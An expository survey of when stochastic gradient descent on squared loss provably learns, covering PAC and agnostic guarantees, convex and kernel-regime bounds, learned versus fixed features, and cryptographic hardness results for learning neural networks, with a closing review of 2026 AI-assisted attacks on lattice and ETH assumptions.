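# Stochastic gradient descent on squared loss: when learning is provably guaranteed, and what data corruption changes

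## What SGD on squared loss does, and what counts as a learning guarantee

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training means changing the weights until the outputs come close to known answers. At each step, SGD takes one or a few examples, computes a small change to the weights that would reduce the error on them, and applies it. This works in practice on a very wide range of problems. Far fewer have proofs that SGD will work for a stated kind of data within a reasonable time, and most of those proofs are for functions much simpler than the networks people use. Much of this theory uses squared loss, the square of the difference between the prediction and the correct answer, and some of it covers data that is partly wrong.

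### The update

Each data point pairs an input x, a list of d numbers such as the pixels of an image, with a label y, the number to predict from x. In the theory, these pairs are independent draws from one fixed distribution that the learner does not know. A network with weights w outputs f(x; w) on input x. In a feedforward network of L layers, each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then applies a fixed function, the activation, to every entry of the result.

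The quantity that matters is the expected squared loss,

R(w) = E (f(x; w) − y)²,

where E stands for the average over the whole distribution, including examples nobody has seen yet. Since the distribution is unknown, nobody can compute R. The computable substitute is the empirical loss, or training loss, which averages the same square over the n examples at hand. SGD picks an example (x, y) and changes the weights by

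wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − 2η (f(x; wₜ) − y) ∇f(x; wₜ).

Here η is the step size, a small positive number. The bracket is the residual, the difference between the prediction and the label, and the gradient ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each weight. The label appears only in the residual.

Plain gradient descent averages this correction over all n examples before each step, so a step takes about n times as much computation as in SGD. Online SGD uses each example once and then discards it. This has a theoretical advantage because each example is a fresh draw from the distribution, so the average step follows the gradient of R rather than the gradient of the training loss.

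The simplest network of interest is a single neuron, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies an activation σ to it, giving σ(w·x). A common activation is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max{z, 0}, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose w = (0.5, 0.5), x = (1, 2) and y = 0.5. The neuron outputs 1.5, so the residual is 1. With η = 0.05, the update subtracts 0.1x from the weights, which gives (0.4, 0.3), and the output on the same input drops to 1.0. If the weighted sum had been negative, the ReLU's slope would have been zero and the weights would not have changed, however large the residual.

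### What a learning guarantee states

The usual definition of successful learning, called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, comes from Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper "A Theory of the Learnable". *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) gives the definition for labels that are 0 or 1, and for squared loss, expected loss replaces the error rate. The definition assumes that some function in a fixed class produced the labels. An algorithm has a learning guarantee for the class if, for every accuracy ε and failure probability δ, it draws at most m examples, runs for at most t steps, and with probability at least 1 − δ returns a predictor whose expected loss is at most ε. Here m and t may depend on d, ε and δ. The guarantee is efficient if m and t grow no faster than a polynomial in d and 1/ε.

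The parameter ε allows for inputs so rare that no sample of reasonable size contains them, and δ allows for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample. Running the algorithm several times on new data and keeping the predictor that does best on a further batch makes δ small, and the number of runs grows only with log(1/δ).

The definition includes running time because computation is often a bigger obstacle than the number of examples. For example, there are at most 2^32,000 classifiers with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each. If one of them produced the labels, then by a standard bound in Servedio's survey, about 2.2 million examples are enough for ε = δ = 0.01, provided the algorithm finds a classifier that agrees with every example. Trying all 2^32,000 settings is infeasible, and for many classes nobody knows a much faster method.

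Valiant's original version is also distribution-free, meaning the algorithm must succeed on any input distribution. A distribution-specific guarantee requires success only on particular distributions, such as Gaussian inputs. Computational hardness makes some restriction of this kind necessary for neural networks.

### When no function fits: OPT and three targets

Learning is realizable when some function in the class fits the labels exactly, which rarely happens with real data. Agnostic learning assumes nothing about the labels, so there may be no function in the class with zero loss. The goal is instead to get close to OPT, the smallest expected loss that any function in the class achieves, which is 0 in the realizable case.

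A positive OPT can have different causes, which Zheng (2026) separates using an exact identity in *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs*. Let g(x) be the average label at input x, and V the variance of the labels around that average. The expected loss of any predictor h is V + E (g(x) − h(x))², so OPT equals V plus the squared distance from g to the nearest function in the class. An OPT of 0.01 may come from random noise with standard deviation 0.1 added to a function in the class, from noiseless labels that no function in the class reproduces, or from tampering with the labels.

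Agnostic learning theorems give one of three bounds. The table shows what each bound allows, omitting the extra ε and using C = 5 as an example constant.

| Target | OPT = 0.01 | OPT = 0.0001 | OPT = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT + ε | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| C·OPT + ε | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| √OPT + ε | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |

A ReLU neuron with a weight vector of length 1 has a mean squared output of 0.5 on standard Gaussian inputs. If the labels roughly follow such a neuron, always predicting 0 gives a loss near 0.5. A bound of 0.1 is better than that, but it is ten times the best neuron's loss. This ratio grows as the data get cleaner, reaching a hundred at OPT = 0.0001, whereas with a constant-factor bound it stays the same.

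Frei, Cao and Gu (2020) reached all three targets in an early paper on gradient descent, *Agnostic Learning of a Single Neuron with Gradient Descent*. They proved OPT + ε for labels equal to a neuron's output plus zero-mean noise. For arbitrary bounded labels, they proved a constant times OPT if the activation is strictly increasing, but only a bound of order √OPT for the ReLU. The constant in the strictly increasing case is 12 times the cube of a ratio of slopes, plus 2. The ratio is at least 1, so the constant is at least 14, and the bound is no better than 0.14 when OPT = 0.01. A constant-factor bound is therefore useful when OPT is small, but may not be when OPT is larger.

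For Gaussian inputs, the later paper *Robustly Learning Monotone Single-Index Models* (Wang, Zarifis and colleagues, 2025) reaches C·OPT + ε even when the neuron's activation is unknown, as long as the activation never decreases and its slope is bounded. Its algorithm does not follow the gradient of any loss. The paper also cites hardness results that rule out C = 1 for efficient algorithms, even on Gaussian inputs.

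Zheng treats networks with one layer of k ReLU neurons and non-negative output weights, again with an algorithm other than SGD. His bound is sharper in that it multiplies only the misfit of the class, leaving the noise variance V with factor 1. But the multiplier is of order k³ log^4.5(2k/ε), and the logarithmic part alone is about 1,800 when k = 1 and ε = 0.01. So the theorem is strong if OPT is all noise, but guarantees little if the misfit is as large as 0.01.

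### Three sources of error

A trained predictor's excess loss is the amount by which its expected loss exceeds that of the best conceivable predictor, which for squared loss is the average label g. Statisticians had long split this excess into two parts. In 2007, *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, by Bottou and Bousquet, added a third for the training algorithm.

- Approximation error is the excess loss of the best function in the class. OPT is this error plus the noise variance V.
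- Estimation error is the further loss from minimising the training loss instead of the expected loss, which nobody can compute.
- Optimisation error is what remains because the algorithm does not actually find the minimum of the training loss.

A guarantee of OPT + ε therefore says that estimation and optimisation error together come to at most ε.

For networks, theorists understand the first two parts fairly well. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews bounds for networks that minimise the training loss exactly. For every target function with smoothness β (roughly, β bounded derivatives), the expected squared error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2β/(2β+d)), up to logarithms. This rate can be slow. With β = 1 and d = 10, the bound needs a million examples to fall to about 0.1, ignoring constants. Like many analyses, these bounds also assume zero optimisation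 error and don't explain how a computer would find the minimum.

Bottou and Bousquet assumed a model linear in its weights and a convex loss, which has a single minimum, so they could treat optimisation error as a question of computing time. Under these assumptions, SGD comes within ρ of the minimum after a number of steps proportional to 1/ρ, regardless of the training set's size. A network is not linear in its weights, and its squared loss is not convex. Frei and colleagues cite work from 1989 and 1995 showing that even for one neuron, the training loss can have a large number of spurious local minima. More steps do not help an algorithm that has settled in one of them, so optimisation error is the main obstacle to guarantees for networks.

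### A vanishing gradient is not yet a good predictor

Proofs about training very often concern the gradient instead of the loss. Such a convergence guarantee is a theorem that the gradient of the training loss tends to zero, so that the weights approach a stationary point. The most general one for networks dates from August 2026 and appears in *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026). It assumes a feedforward network with L ≥ 2 layers, and holds for any width, starting weights and dataset. Mu and Klabjan prove that within T steps, gradient descent passes through a point where the squared length of the gradient is at most a constant times 1/T^(1/L).

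Most convergence proofs need the gradient to change at a limited rate as the weights move. In a network the layers multiply one another, so the loss can curve more and more sharply as the weights grow. To get round this, Mu and Klabjan bound the change in the gradient by the distance moved times a polynomial of degree 2L − 2 in the size of the weights. They then set each step size in inverse proportion to such a polynomial. Every step then lowers the training loss by at least the step size times the squared gradient length, divided by 2L. The loss cannot fall below zero, so these decreases have a finite sum. The weights may grow without limit, which shrinks the steps, but the polynomial grows no faster than T^((L−1)/L). Over T steps the step sizes therefore add up to at least the order of T^(1/L), so the smallest squared gradient is at most of order T^(−1/L).

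The theorem's conditions are mild, but it covers full-batch gradient descent, not SGD. The activation must be smooth, so tanh, the sigmoid and GELU (a smoothed relative of the ReLU) qualify but the ReLU does not. For a network with L layers, halving the bound takes 2^L times as many steps, or 1,024 times as many for ten layers. The prescribed step size for four layers of width 512 is less than one billionth. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, Mu and Klabjan replaced the constants with a tunable factor and used small batches and a different loss, so the results support the form of their step-size rule more than the theorem as stated.

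None of this bounds the loss. Consider a two-layer tanh network with every weight at zero, which outputs zero on all inputs. Changing only the first layer has no effect because the second layer multiplies its output by zero, and changing only the second layer has no effect because its inputs are all zero. The gradient is therefore zero whatever the labels are, so gradient descent never changes the weights. The theorem holds from the first step, but the network keeps predicting zero. Random starting weights avoid this case, but the theorem does not rule out others. In one of the CIFAR-10 experiments, a two-layer network's loss fell quickly and then levelled off above the losses of the deeper networks. When Mu and Klabjan extended the run to 1,000 passes through the data, the weights kept growing while the loss hardly changed, which they interpreted as an approach to a stationary point at infinity.

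Reaching the global minimum of the training loss would not guarantee learning either. Suppose the labels are coin tosses, 0 or 1, and a large network fits all n of them exactly. The training loss and its gradient are then zero. If the network also outputs 0 or 1 on new inputs, it is wrong half the time, so its expected loss is 0.5, twice that of always predicting 1/2.

So SGD can converge without learning, either because the stationary point it reaches is not a global minimum or because the training loss is low but the expected loss is not. The first problem cannot occur when the loss is convex in the weights, because every point with zero gradient is then a global minimum. Enough data, or a fresh example at every step, can address the second.

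## Where the guarantee needs almost no assumption on the inputs: linear models and very wide networks

Online SGD on a linear predictor avoids both problems. A linear predictor outputs the weighted sum w·x with no activation, so its squared loss on one example is (w·x − y)². Along any straight line in weight space, w·x − y changes at a constant rate, so its square is either an upward parabola or constant, which makes the loss convex. Averaging over examples preserves convexity, so the expected loss R is convex for every distribution of inputs and labels.

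With a ReLU, the squared loss can be non-convex even in one dimension. For x = 1 and y = 1, the loss of a ReLU neuron is 1 at w = −1 and 0 at w = 1. If the loss were convex, it would be at most 0.5 at the midpoint, w = 0, but it is 1 there.

### The bound, step by step

Suppose every input has length at most 1 and every label lies between −1 and 1. Let u be the best weight vector of length at most 1. SGD starts at w₁ = 0, uses T fresh examples, and returns the average w̄ of the weight vectors w₁, …, w_T. Let ℓₜ be the loss on example t and vₜ its gradient at wₜ, so each update subtracts ηvₜ. The proof in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's 2014 textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* tracks the distance from wₜ to u.

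1. Expanding the square gives ‖wₜ₊₁ − u‖² = ‖wₜ − u‖² − 2η vₜ·(wₜ − u) + η²‖vₜ‖².
2. A convex function lies above its tangents, so ℓₜ(wₜ) − ℓₜ(u) ≤ vₜ·(wₜ − u). When SGD does worse than u on an example, the middle term in step 1 pulls the weights towards u.
3. Summed over all T steps, the distances cancel except for the first, which is at most 1, and the last, which is at least 0. This leaves Σ (ℓₜ(wₜ) − ℓₜ(u)) ≤ 1/(2η) + (η/2) Σ ‖vₜ‖².
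4. For squared loss, vₜ is 2(wₜ·xₜ − yₜ)xₜ, so ‖vₜ‖² ≤ 4ℓₜ(wₜ). The last term in step 3 is therefore at most 2η Σ ℓₜ(wₜ).
5. The weights wₜ depend only on earlier examples, so ℓₜ(wₜ) equals R(wₜ) on average. By convexity, R(w̄) is at most the average of the R(wₜ). Dividing by T gives (1 − 2η) E R(w̄) ≤ R(u) + 1/(2ηT).

Setting η = 1/(2√T) and rearranging,

E R(w̄) − R(u) ≤ (1 + R(u))/(√T − 1) ≤ 2/(√T − 1).

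The second inequality holds because u's loss is no higher than the zero vector's, which is at most 1. The bound is essentially 2/√T, or 0.02 after 10,000 examples. Squared loss helps in step 4 because its gradient is small whenever the loss is small. The textbook's general theorem for convex losses uses only a cap on the gradient's length, which is 4 here, and gives 4/√T. If some u fits the labels exactly, a constant step size of 1/4 lowers the bound to 4/T, or 0.0004 after 10,000 examples.

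The proof uses only the range of the labels, so this is an agnostic guarantee of OPT + ε. The inputs may be discrete, lopsided or strongly correlated, but the examples must be fresh. Sutherland (2023), in *(Stochastic) Gradient Descent*, notes that the argument covers only one pass over the data, because on a second pass the weights already depend on the example.

The dimension d does not appear in the bound, but it can affect it through the lengths of the vectors. If u has length B instead of 1, the same argument gives 2B/(√T − B), so the same accuracy takes about B² times as many examples. For instance, inputs with 100 coordinates of ±1 have length 10. After they are scaled down to length 1, a predictor that copies one coordinate needs a weight of 10, so B = 10 and the bound reaches 0.02 only after a million examples.

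### Fixed features and kernels

The proof requires a predictor that is linear in its weights, but the predictor can be nonlinear in the input. SGD can therefore run on features ψ(x), provided they are fixed in advance. In an example from the textbook, the inputs are the whole numbers from −10 to 10, and the label is +1 if |x| > 2 and −1 otherwise. No single cut-off on x separates the two labels, but a cut-off of 5 on the feature x² does. If x has d coordinates, using all products of up to k coordinates as features makes every polynomial of degree k a linear predictor. For fixed k, the number of these features grows in proportion to d^k, and it is 176,851 when d = 100 and k = 3.

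A kernel method avoids writing out the features. Each SGD step adds a multiple of ψ(xₜ) to the weights, so training and prediction need only the kernel, the inner product K(x, x′) = ψ(x)·ψ(x′). When the features are suitably scaled products of coordinates, the kernel equals (1 + x·x′)^k, which takes about d operations to compute. The SGD bound depends on lengths, not on the number of features, so it holds even with infinitely many features.

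### How a wide network becomes linear

Networks can fit this pattern in two ways. The simpler way is to leave the hidden layers at their random starting weights and train only the output layer. The hidden neurons are then fixed random features, and the network is exactly linear in the trained weights.

The other way is to train the hidden weights too, but with a very large number of neurons. Take a two-layer network f(x) = m^(−1/2) Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x) with m neurons, where each aᵢ is 1 or −1. To change an output by about 1, SGD needs to move each wᵢ by only about 1/√m, because each neuron then contributes about 1/m and there are m of them. With a million neurons, that is a shift of about 0.001. Over such short distances the network is close to its linear approximation,

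f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀).

This is a linear model whose features are the gradients at the random starting weights w₀. Its kernel is called the neural tangent kernel, and training that stays close to this approximation is called the kernel regime.

*SGD Learns the Conjugate Kernel Class of the Network* (Daniely, 2017) used this closeness to prove the first polynomial-time guarantee for standard SGD on networks with more than two layers. SGD trains every layer, starting from random hidden weights and an output layer of zeros. The guarantee is relative to the best function of norm at most M in the conjugate kernel space, the function space that corresponds to random hidden layers. If the network is wide enough and the steps are small enough, the expected loss comes within ε of that function's loss after a number of steps proportional to M²/ε². The theorem holds for any distribution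 of suitably normalised inputs. SGD therefore learns polynomials of any constant degree in polynomial time, as long as their coefficients are not too large.

The theorem guarantees good weights at some step but doesn't identify which one, so a learner would have to compare candidates on held-out data. It also requires a loss with bounded slope, which squared loss has only if predictions and labels stay bounded. The class it covers is also small. Daniely measured a class's capacity by the number of examples needed to reach 90% accuracy on it. For a two-layer ReLU network with n hidden neurons, the guaranteed class has a capacity of order n^(1/3), compared with n² for everything the network can express. With n = 1,000 and constants ignored, those capacities are 10 and a million. Daniely deliberately chose a small class because hardness results already made a guarantee for the full class look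 hopeless.

A year later, *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang, 2018) compared the learner with a more familiar competitor, a smaller neural network. The learner is a wide two-layer ReLU network in which SGD changes only the hidden weights. The inputs have length 1 but are otherwise arbitrary. Averaged over the training steps, the expected loss is at most OPT + ε, where OPT is the loss of the best network with p neurons and a smooth activation such as tanh or sine. The number of examples needed is polynomial in p and 1/ε and almost independent of the learner's width.

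A polynomial bound can still be very large. This one depends on a complexity measure for the target's activation, which includes a constant that Allen-Zhu and colleagues illustrate with the value 10,000. The theorem requires ε to be smaller than one over this measure, and the number of steps grows with the square of the measure divided by ε². With that constant, the bound exceeds 10^16 steps even for a single tanh neuron, so the theorem shows how the required computation grows but does not describe any realistic training run.

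For three-layer networks, the same paper goes beyond the kernel regime by using a quadratic approximation of the network instead of a linear one. This covers products of two-layer functions, but the paper also changes the training algorithm by adding noise, weight decay and a further penalty on the weights.

### Competing with the best polynomial

Vempala and Wilmes (2019), in *Gradient Descent for One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, studied how much random features can capture and what resources this takes when inputs are distributed uniformly on the unit sphere. This is a much stronger assumption than in the two earlier theorems. Their network has one hidden layer of fixed random neurons. Gradient descent on squared loss trains the output weights, starting from zero and using the same sample at every step.

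For a bounded target g, let ε₀ be the root-mean-square distance from g to the best polynomial of degree k. If we treat the size of g as constant, a network with d^O(k) · poly(1/ε) neurons, trained on d^O(k) · poly(1/ε) examples, reaches a loss of at most ε₀ + ε after d^O(k) log(1/ε) steps. The polynomial's squared loss is ε₀², so for small ε₀ the bound as stated is of the √OPT kind. The target must also be odd, meaning g(−x) = −g(x), for sigmoid neurons, and even for ReLUs. This is because, without bias terms, sigmoids have no even-degree part beyond a constant, and ReLUs have no odd-degree part beyond the linear one.

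Gradient descent needs more steps as the degree k grows because the gradient is smaller for higher-degree parts of the target. Suppose the residual is a spherical harmonic of degree j, one of the basic polynomials into which any function on the sphere decomposes. The gradient for the output weight of a neuron with direction v is then the same harmonic evaluated at v, times a constant that depends on j, d and the activation. This constant shrinks by powers of d as j grows, so gradient descent fits the low-degree parts of the target first and takes d^O(k) steps to reach degree k.

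Vempala and Wilmes also proved a nearly matching lower bound. For some families of degree-k polynomials, any method that relies on approximate averages over the data (statistical queries) needs d^Ω(k) of them, even though about k log d examples contain enough information to identify the target. Gradient descent is such a method on any architecture, so changing the network would not avoid the bound for these polynomials.

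### The price of fixed features

Many targets are much simpler than a general polynomial of degree k. For example, a target may depend on a single direction u, so that y = q(u·x) for some polynomial q. Kernel methods gain little from this simplicity because their features do not adapt to the labels.

Counting dimensions gives a lower bound on the average loss of any kernel method. After n examples, the method predicts with a weighted sum of the n functions K(x₁, ·), …, K(xₙ, ·), and the labels affect only the weights. Suppose the inputs are uniform on the sphere, and q is chosen so that q(u·x) has mean square 1 and no correlation with any polynomial of degree below k. As u ranges over all directions, these targets spread evenly over a space of M dimensions, where M is about d^k/k!. The n functions span at most n dimensions, so on average over u they capture at most a fraction n/M of the target's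 mean square. For d = 100 and k = 3, M is 171,600, so after 10,000 examples the average loss is still at least 94% of the loss from always predicting zero.

SGD can do far better on some of these one-direction targets when it moves the hidden weights substantially. In *Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD*, Mousavi-Hosseini, Park and colleagues (2022) studied Gaussian inputs and labels f(u·x) plus noise, where f never decreases. They proved that online SGD with weight decay turns the neurons of a ReLU network towards u, using a number of examples nearly linear in d. This holds even if f is a polynomial of high odd degree p, such as z^p. For every kernel that treats all directions alike, they cite a lower bound of d^Ω(p) examples. Their ReLU theorem uses losses with bounded slope, such as the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for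 large ones. Monotone targets are also favourable because they always correlate with u·x, which gives SGD an early signal about the direction.

Image experiments initially made the kernel view look better than it does now. Daniely cited CIFAR-10 results in which the conjugate kernel space contained predictors almost as good as the trained network. Allen-Zhu and colleagues later cited 77% accuracy for the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide network, compared with 96% for a ResNet, a standard deep image network.

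The limits above apply to fixed kernels, but a kernel method can also learn features by using its first fit to choose better ones. The gradient of a fitted predictor points along the input directions that affect its output, so averaging the outer product of this gradient with itself over the inputs reveals those directions. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves this for targets that depend on several hidden directions.

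Until recently, every proof that learned features save computation assumed a particular input distribution. These proofs covered cases such as Gaussian inputs with a few relevant directions, and sparse parities, where the label is the product of a few ±1 inputs. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) removed the assumption and settled an open question that Feldman and colleagues had posed at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory.

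In this construction, the input has m blocks of m² bits each. Every block has its own hidden condition, which requires certain bits to be 1 and others to be 0, and the label is positive if at least one block meets its condition. A fixed list of features must contain at least 2^(cm) of them, for some constant c > 0, to express all such functions as signs of linear predictors. Barzilai instead trains a two-layer ReLU network in which each neuron takes one block as input. The hidden layer is trained for a single step using only the signs of a noisy gradient, and SGD then trains the output layer. After the first step, some neurons count the bits in their block whose values match none of a small group of positive examples. Combining these counts is a convex problem, so the standard SGD bound applies to training the output layer.

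Training takes time exp(O(m^(2/3) log²(m/ε))) under any input distribution, and the number of fixed features required grows faster than any power of this training time. The theorem uses logistic loss instead of squared loss and assumes noiseless labels. The training time is not polynomial, because with d = m³ input bits the exponent grows like d^(2/9), up to logarithmic factors.

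## Why no efficient method can have a guarantee for all data

The guarantees of Daniely, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, and Barzilai assume almost nothing about the inputs, but each covers only a small subset of the functions that networks can express. Better proofs may cover more functions, but unless most of cryptography is insecure, no proof can cover every network of polynomial size, for SGD or any other polynomial-time algorithm.

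### The argument, premise by premise

A network can imitate any program that runs in polynomial time. For inputs of a fixed length, such a program can be written as a polynomial number of AND, OR and NOT gates, and a few ReLU neurons can compute each gate. For bits a and b, ReLU(a + b − 1) equals a AND b, and 1 − a equals NOT a.

If training always found the network with the lowest training loss, it would learn any function that some network computes exactly, because the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the number of bits in the weights. So training would learn every efficiently computable function.

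Pseudorandom functions contradict this conclusion. For each secret key k, a pseudorandom function family has a function F_k that maps n-bit inputs to 0 or 1. Anyone with the key can compute F_k quickly, but no efficient algorithm without the key can tell its values from independent coin tosses. Such families exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs. Nearly all of cryptography depends on one-way functions.

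An efficient learner that sees examples (x, F_k(x)) at random inputs x cannot reach a squared loss of 0.2 for typical keys. Always predicting 1/2 gives a loss of 0.25, and if the labels were coin tosses, no predictor could do better on new inputs. So if the learner reached 0.2, a few thousand new examples would be enough to tell F_k from coin tosses, which contradicts the definition. Therefore, no efficient training method always finds the best network.

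AES, a widely used cipher, is a practical example. With the key fixed, each output bit is a function of 128 input bits. A circuit with tens of thousands of gates can compute this function, so a neural network of roughly that size can compute it exactly. A training method that found such a network from examples would break AES.

Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that SGD on squared loss can simulate every efficient (polynomial-time) learning algorithm if it rounds its gradients to a precision finer than 1/(8b), where b is the number of examples per step. For b = 100, ten bits are enough. The simulation needs a special network whose architecture and starting weights encode the other algorithm, so the theorem does not describe SGD on ordinary networks. With coarse gradients and large batches, SGD can do no more than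 a learner that receives only approximate averages over the data.

### Hard to fit and hard to predict

The mildest hardness result applies only to finding a network's weights. In 1992, Blum and Rivest proved that finding the weights with the lowest training loss is NP-hard for a network with just two hidden neurons. Abbe and colleagues note that this holds even if some setting of the weights fits the data exactly. An NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is unlikely.

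But a learner does not have to return a network of the same shape as the target. Servedio calls results like Blum and Rivest's representation-dependent, and a standard example shows how a learner can sometimes avoid the difficulty by returning a different kind of function. Suppose the label is 1 if at least one of three AND conditions on n bits holds. Finding three such conditions that fit the data is NP-hard. Multiplying out turns the same function into an AND of many small conditions, each of which requires at least one of three bits to have a given value. There are about (2n)³ possible small conditions, or 8 million for n = 100. A learner can start with all of them and delete every one that a positive example violates. After a polynomial number of examples, the AND of the remaining conditions predicts well. Training a network much wider than the target also uses this freedom to return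 a function of a different form.

Representation-independent hardness rules out this workaround because it covers every predictor that a computer can evaluate efficiently. It requires the stronger assumption that some problem is hard on average, not only in the worst case. The pseudorandom function argument is of this kind, but its networks can be deep. A single hidden layer is enough if the inputs are bits, as Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024) note in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, citing Klivans and Sherstov (2009).

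### Hard even with Gaussian inputs and exact labels

Daniely and Vardi showed in 2021 that networks with three hidden layers are no easier to learn on Gaussian inputs than on bits. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, explain the method, which turns a hard function f on d bits into a hard function on Gaussian inputs.

1. Take an example (x, f(x)). For each bit, draw the absolute value of a standard Gaussian and give it a plus sign if the bit is 1 and a minus sign if it is 0. Because the bits are random, the resulting vector z is exactly standard Gaussian, and its signs give back x.
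2. The obvious label for z is f(x) itself. But this label jumps when a coordinate of z crosses zero, and a ReLU network with weights of moderate size cannot jump. So replace the sign with a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 between −δ and δ.
3. Inside that strip the ramp does not produce a proper bit. Add a penalty for each coordinate that equals 1 inside the strip and falls to 0 at distance 2δ. Subtract the penalties from the output of f and apply a ReLU, so that the result is 0 if any coordinate lies in the strip.
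4. The new label is ReLU(f(x) − penalties), and anyone who has x's label and z can compute it without knowing f. A learner for the Gaussian problem would therefore also yield a predictor for f.

For d = 100 and δ = 0.0001, the penalties affect at most about 1.6% of inputs, so the new function is nearly as informative as f.

The ramp and the final ReLU add two hidden layers to a network for f. Daniely and Vardi used functions with one hidden layer, so the full network has three. Their functions come from a local pseudorandom generator, which expands a random seed of n bits into n^c bits, for some c > 1. No efficient algorithm can distinguish these bits from random ones. "Local" means that each output bit depends on only a constant number of seed bits. In the learning problem, each output bit is a label, the input encodes which seed bits it depends on, and the seed takes the place of the unknown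 weights. If these generators exist, no efficient learner can guarantee a squared loss of even 1/64.

Chen and colleagues reduced the number of hidden layers to two by starting from a different problem, learning with rounding (LWR). The secret is a vector w of whole numbers modulo q, and the label of an input x is w·x modulo q, rounded to one of p evenly spaced values. With q = 16, p = 4, w = (3, 5) and x = (7, 6), w·x is 51, which is 3 modulo 16. Multiplying by p/q gives 0.75, which rounds to 1, so the label is 1/4. The better-known problem of learning with errors (LWE) adds a small random error instead of rounding. Rounding is deterministic, so a network can reproduce the LWR labels exactly.

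An LWR label depends on x only through one whole number with polynomially many possible values, and Chen and colleagues used this to drop the final ReLU. Doing so requires a larger network, so they have to assume that LWR is hard even for algorithms that take somewhat more than polynomial time. Their theorem also rules out only a loss that shrinks polynomially as d grows, which makes it weaker than Daniely and Vardi's in that respect.

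Chen and colleagues also proved that if the learning with errors (LWE) problem is hard, there are ReLU networks of some constant depth that no efficient learner can predict to within a small constant loss, even if it can ask for the label of any input it chooses.

For networks with one hidden layer, the proof by Li and colleagues requires a little Gaussian noise in the labels, whose size may be any inverse polynomial in d. The networks they show are hard to learn follow a rapid zigzag along one hidden direction. The frequency is at least 2√d, or 200 periods per unit of length when d = 10,000, so a small error in the direction scrambles the prediction. If GapSVP is hard for quantum computers, no efficient learner does noticeably better than a constant prediction. GapSVP is the problem of estimating, up to a polynomial factor, the length of the shortest non-zero vector in a lattice, which is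 the set of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors. The proof does not cover labels without noise, where some fragile lattice-based algorithms do succeed on related problems.

| Hidden layers | Inputs and labels | Assumption | What no efficient algorithm can do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (two neurons) | any dataset, exact labels | P ≠ NP | always find the best weights | Blum and Rivest |
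| 1 | bits, exact labels | standard cryptographic assumptions | learn with any predictor | Klivans and Sherstov |
| 3 | Gaussian, exact labels | local pseudorandom generators exist | reach a loss of 1/64 | Daniely and Vardi |
| 2 | Gaussian, exact labels | LWR is hard beyond polynomial time | reach every inverse-polynomial loss | Chen and colleagues |
| 1 | Gaussian, slightly noisy labels | GapSVP is hard for quantum computers | noticeably beat a constant | Li and colleagues |

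### The assumptions after the attacks of 2026

Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, and AI systems found several new attacks on related problems in 2026. As of early December, none of the assumptions in the table has been refuted, but some related assumptions have.

The most prominent attack affects structured versions of LWE, called Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, which practical encryption uses because their keys are shorter. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain problems of this type, which an internal version of its model Claude had found. For lattices of fixed rank, its running time is n^O(log n), only slightly more than polynomial. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers with early access to the results, reports in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic found no better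 quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better classical attack on mainstream lattice systems, structured or unstructured. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that three companion papers support the security of lattice cryptography. The theorems of Chen and colleagues and of Li and colleagues rely on unstructured problems, so the attack does not refute their assumptions. The quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson likewise describes generic LWE as "apparently still standing" in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026).

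*A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) slightly weakens the case that unstructured LWE is hard. It gives an algorithm that takes time 2^Θ(n/ln ln n). Since ln ln n is below 3 even for n = 1,000,000, this is barely faster than exponential and very far from polynomial. The algorithm also requires either very small errors or a modulus larger than any polynomial, so it does not cover the usual case of a polynomial modulus with polynomially large errors.

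Even apart from these attacks, the hardness of LWR is less well supported than that of LWE. For a polynomial modulus q, the known proofs that LWR is as hard as LWE work only if the number of examples is small relative to q. A learner may use any polynomial number of examples, so Chen and colleagues had to assume separately that LWR is hard.

In October, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that certain logical satisfiability problems require exponential time. None of the theorems here uses that hypothesis. Blum and Rivest's theorem needs only P ≠ NP, which the refutation leaves open. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with Smart's prompting, uses the refutation to derive attacks on some forms of LWE, but these attacks still take much longer than polynomial time. Szeider calculates in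 *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the refutation's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search for every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, so it has no practical effect on these results.

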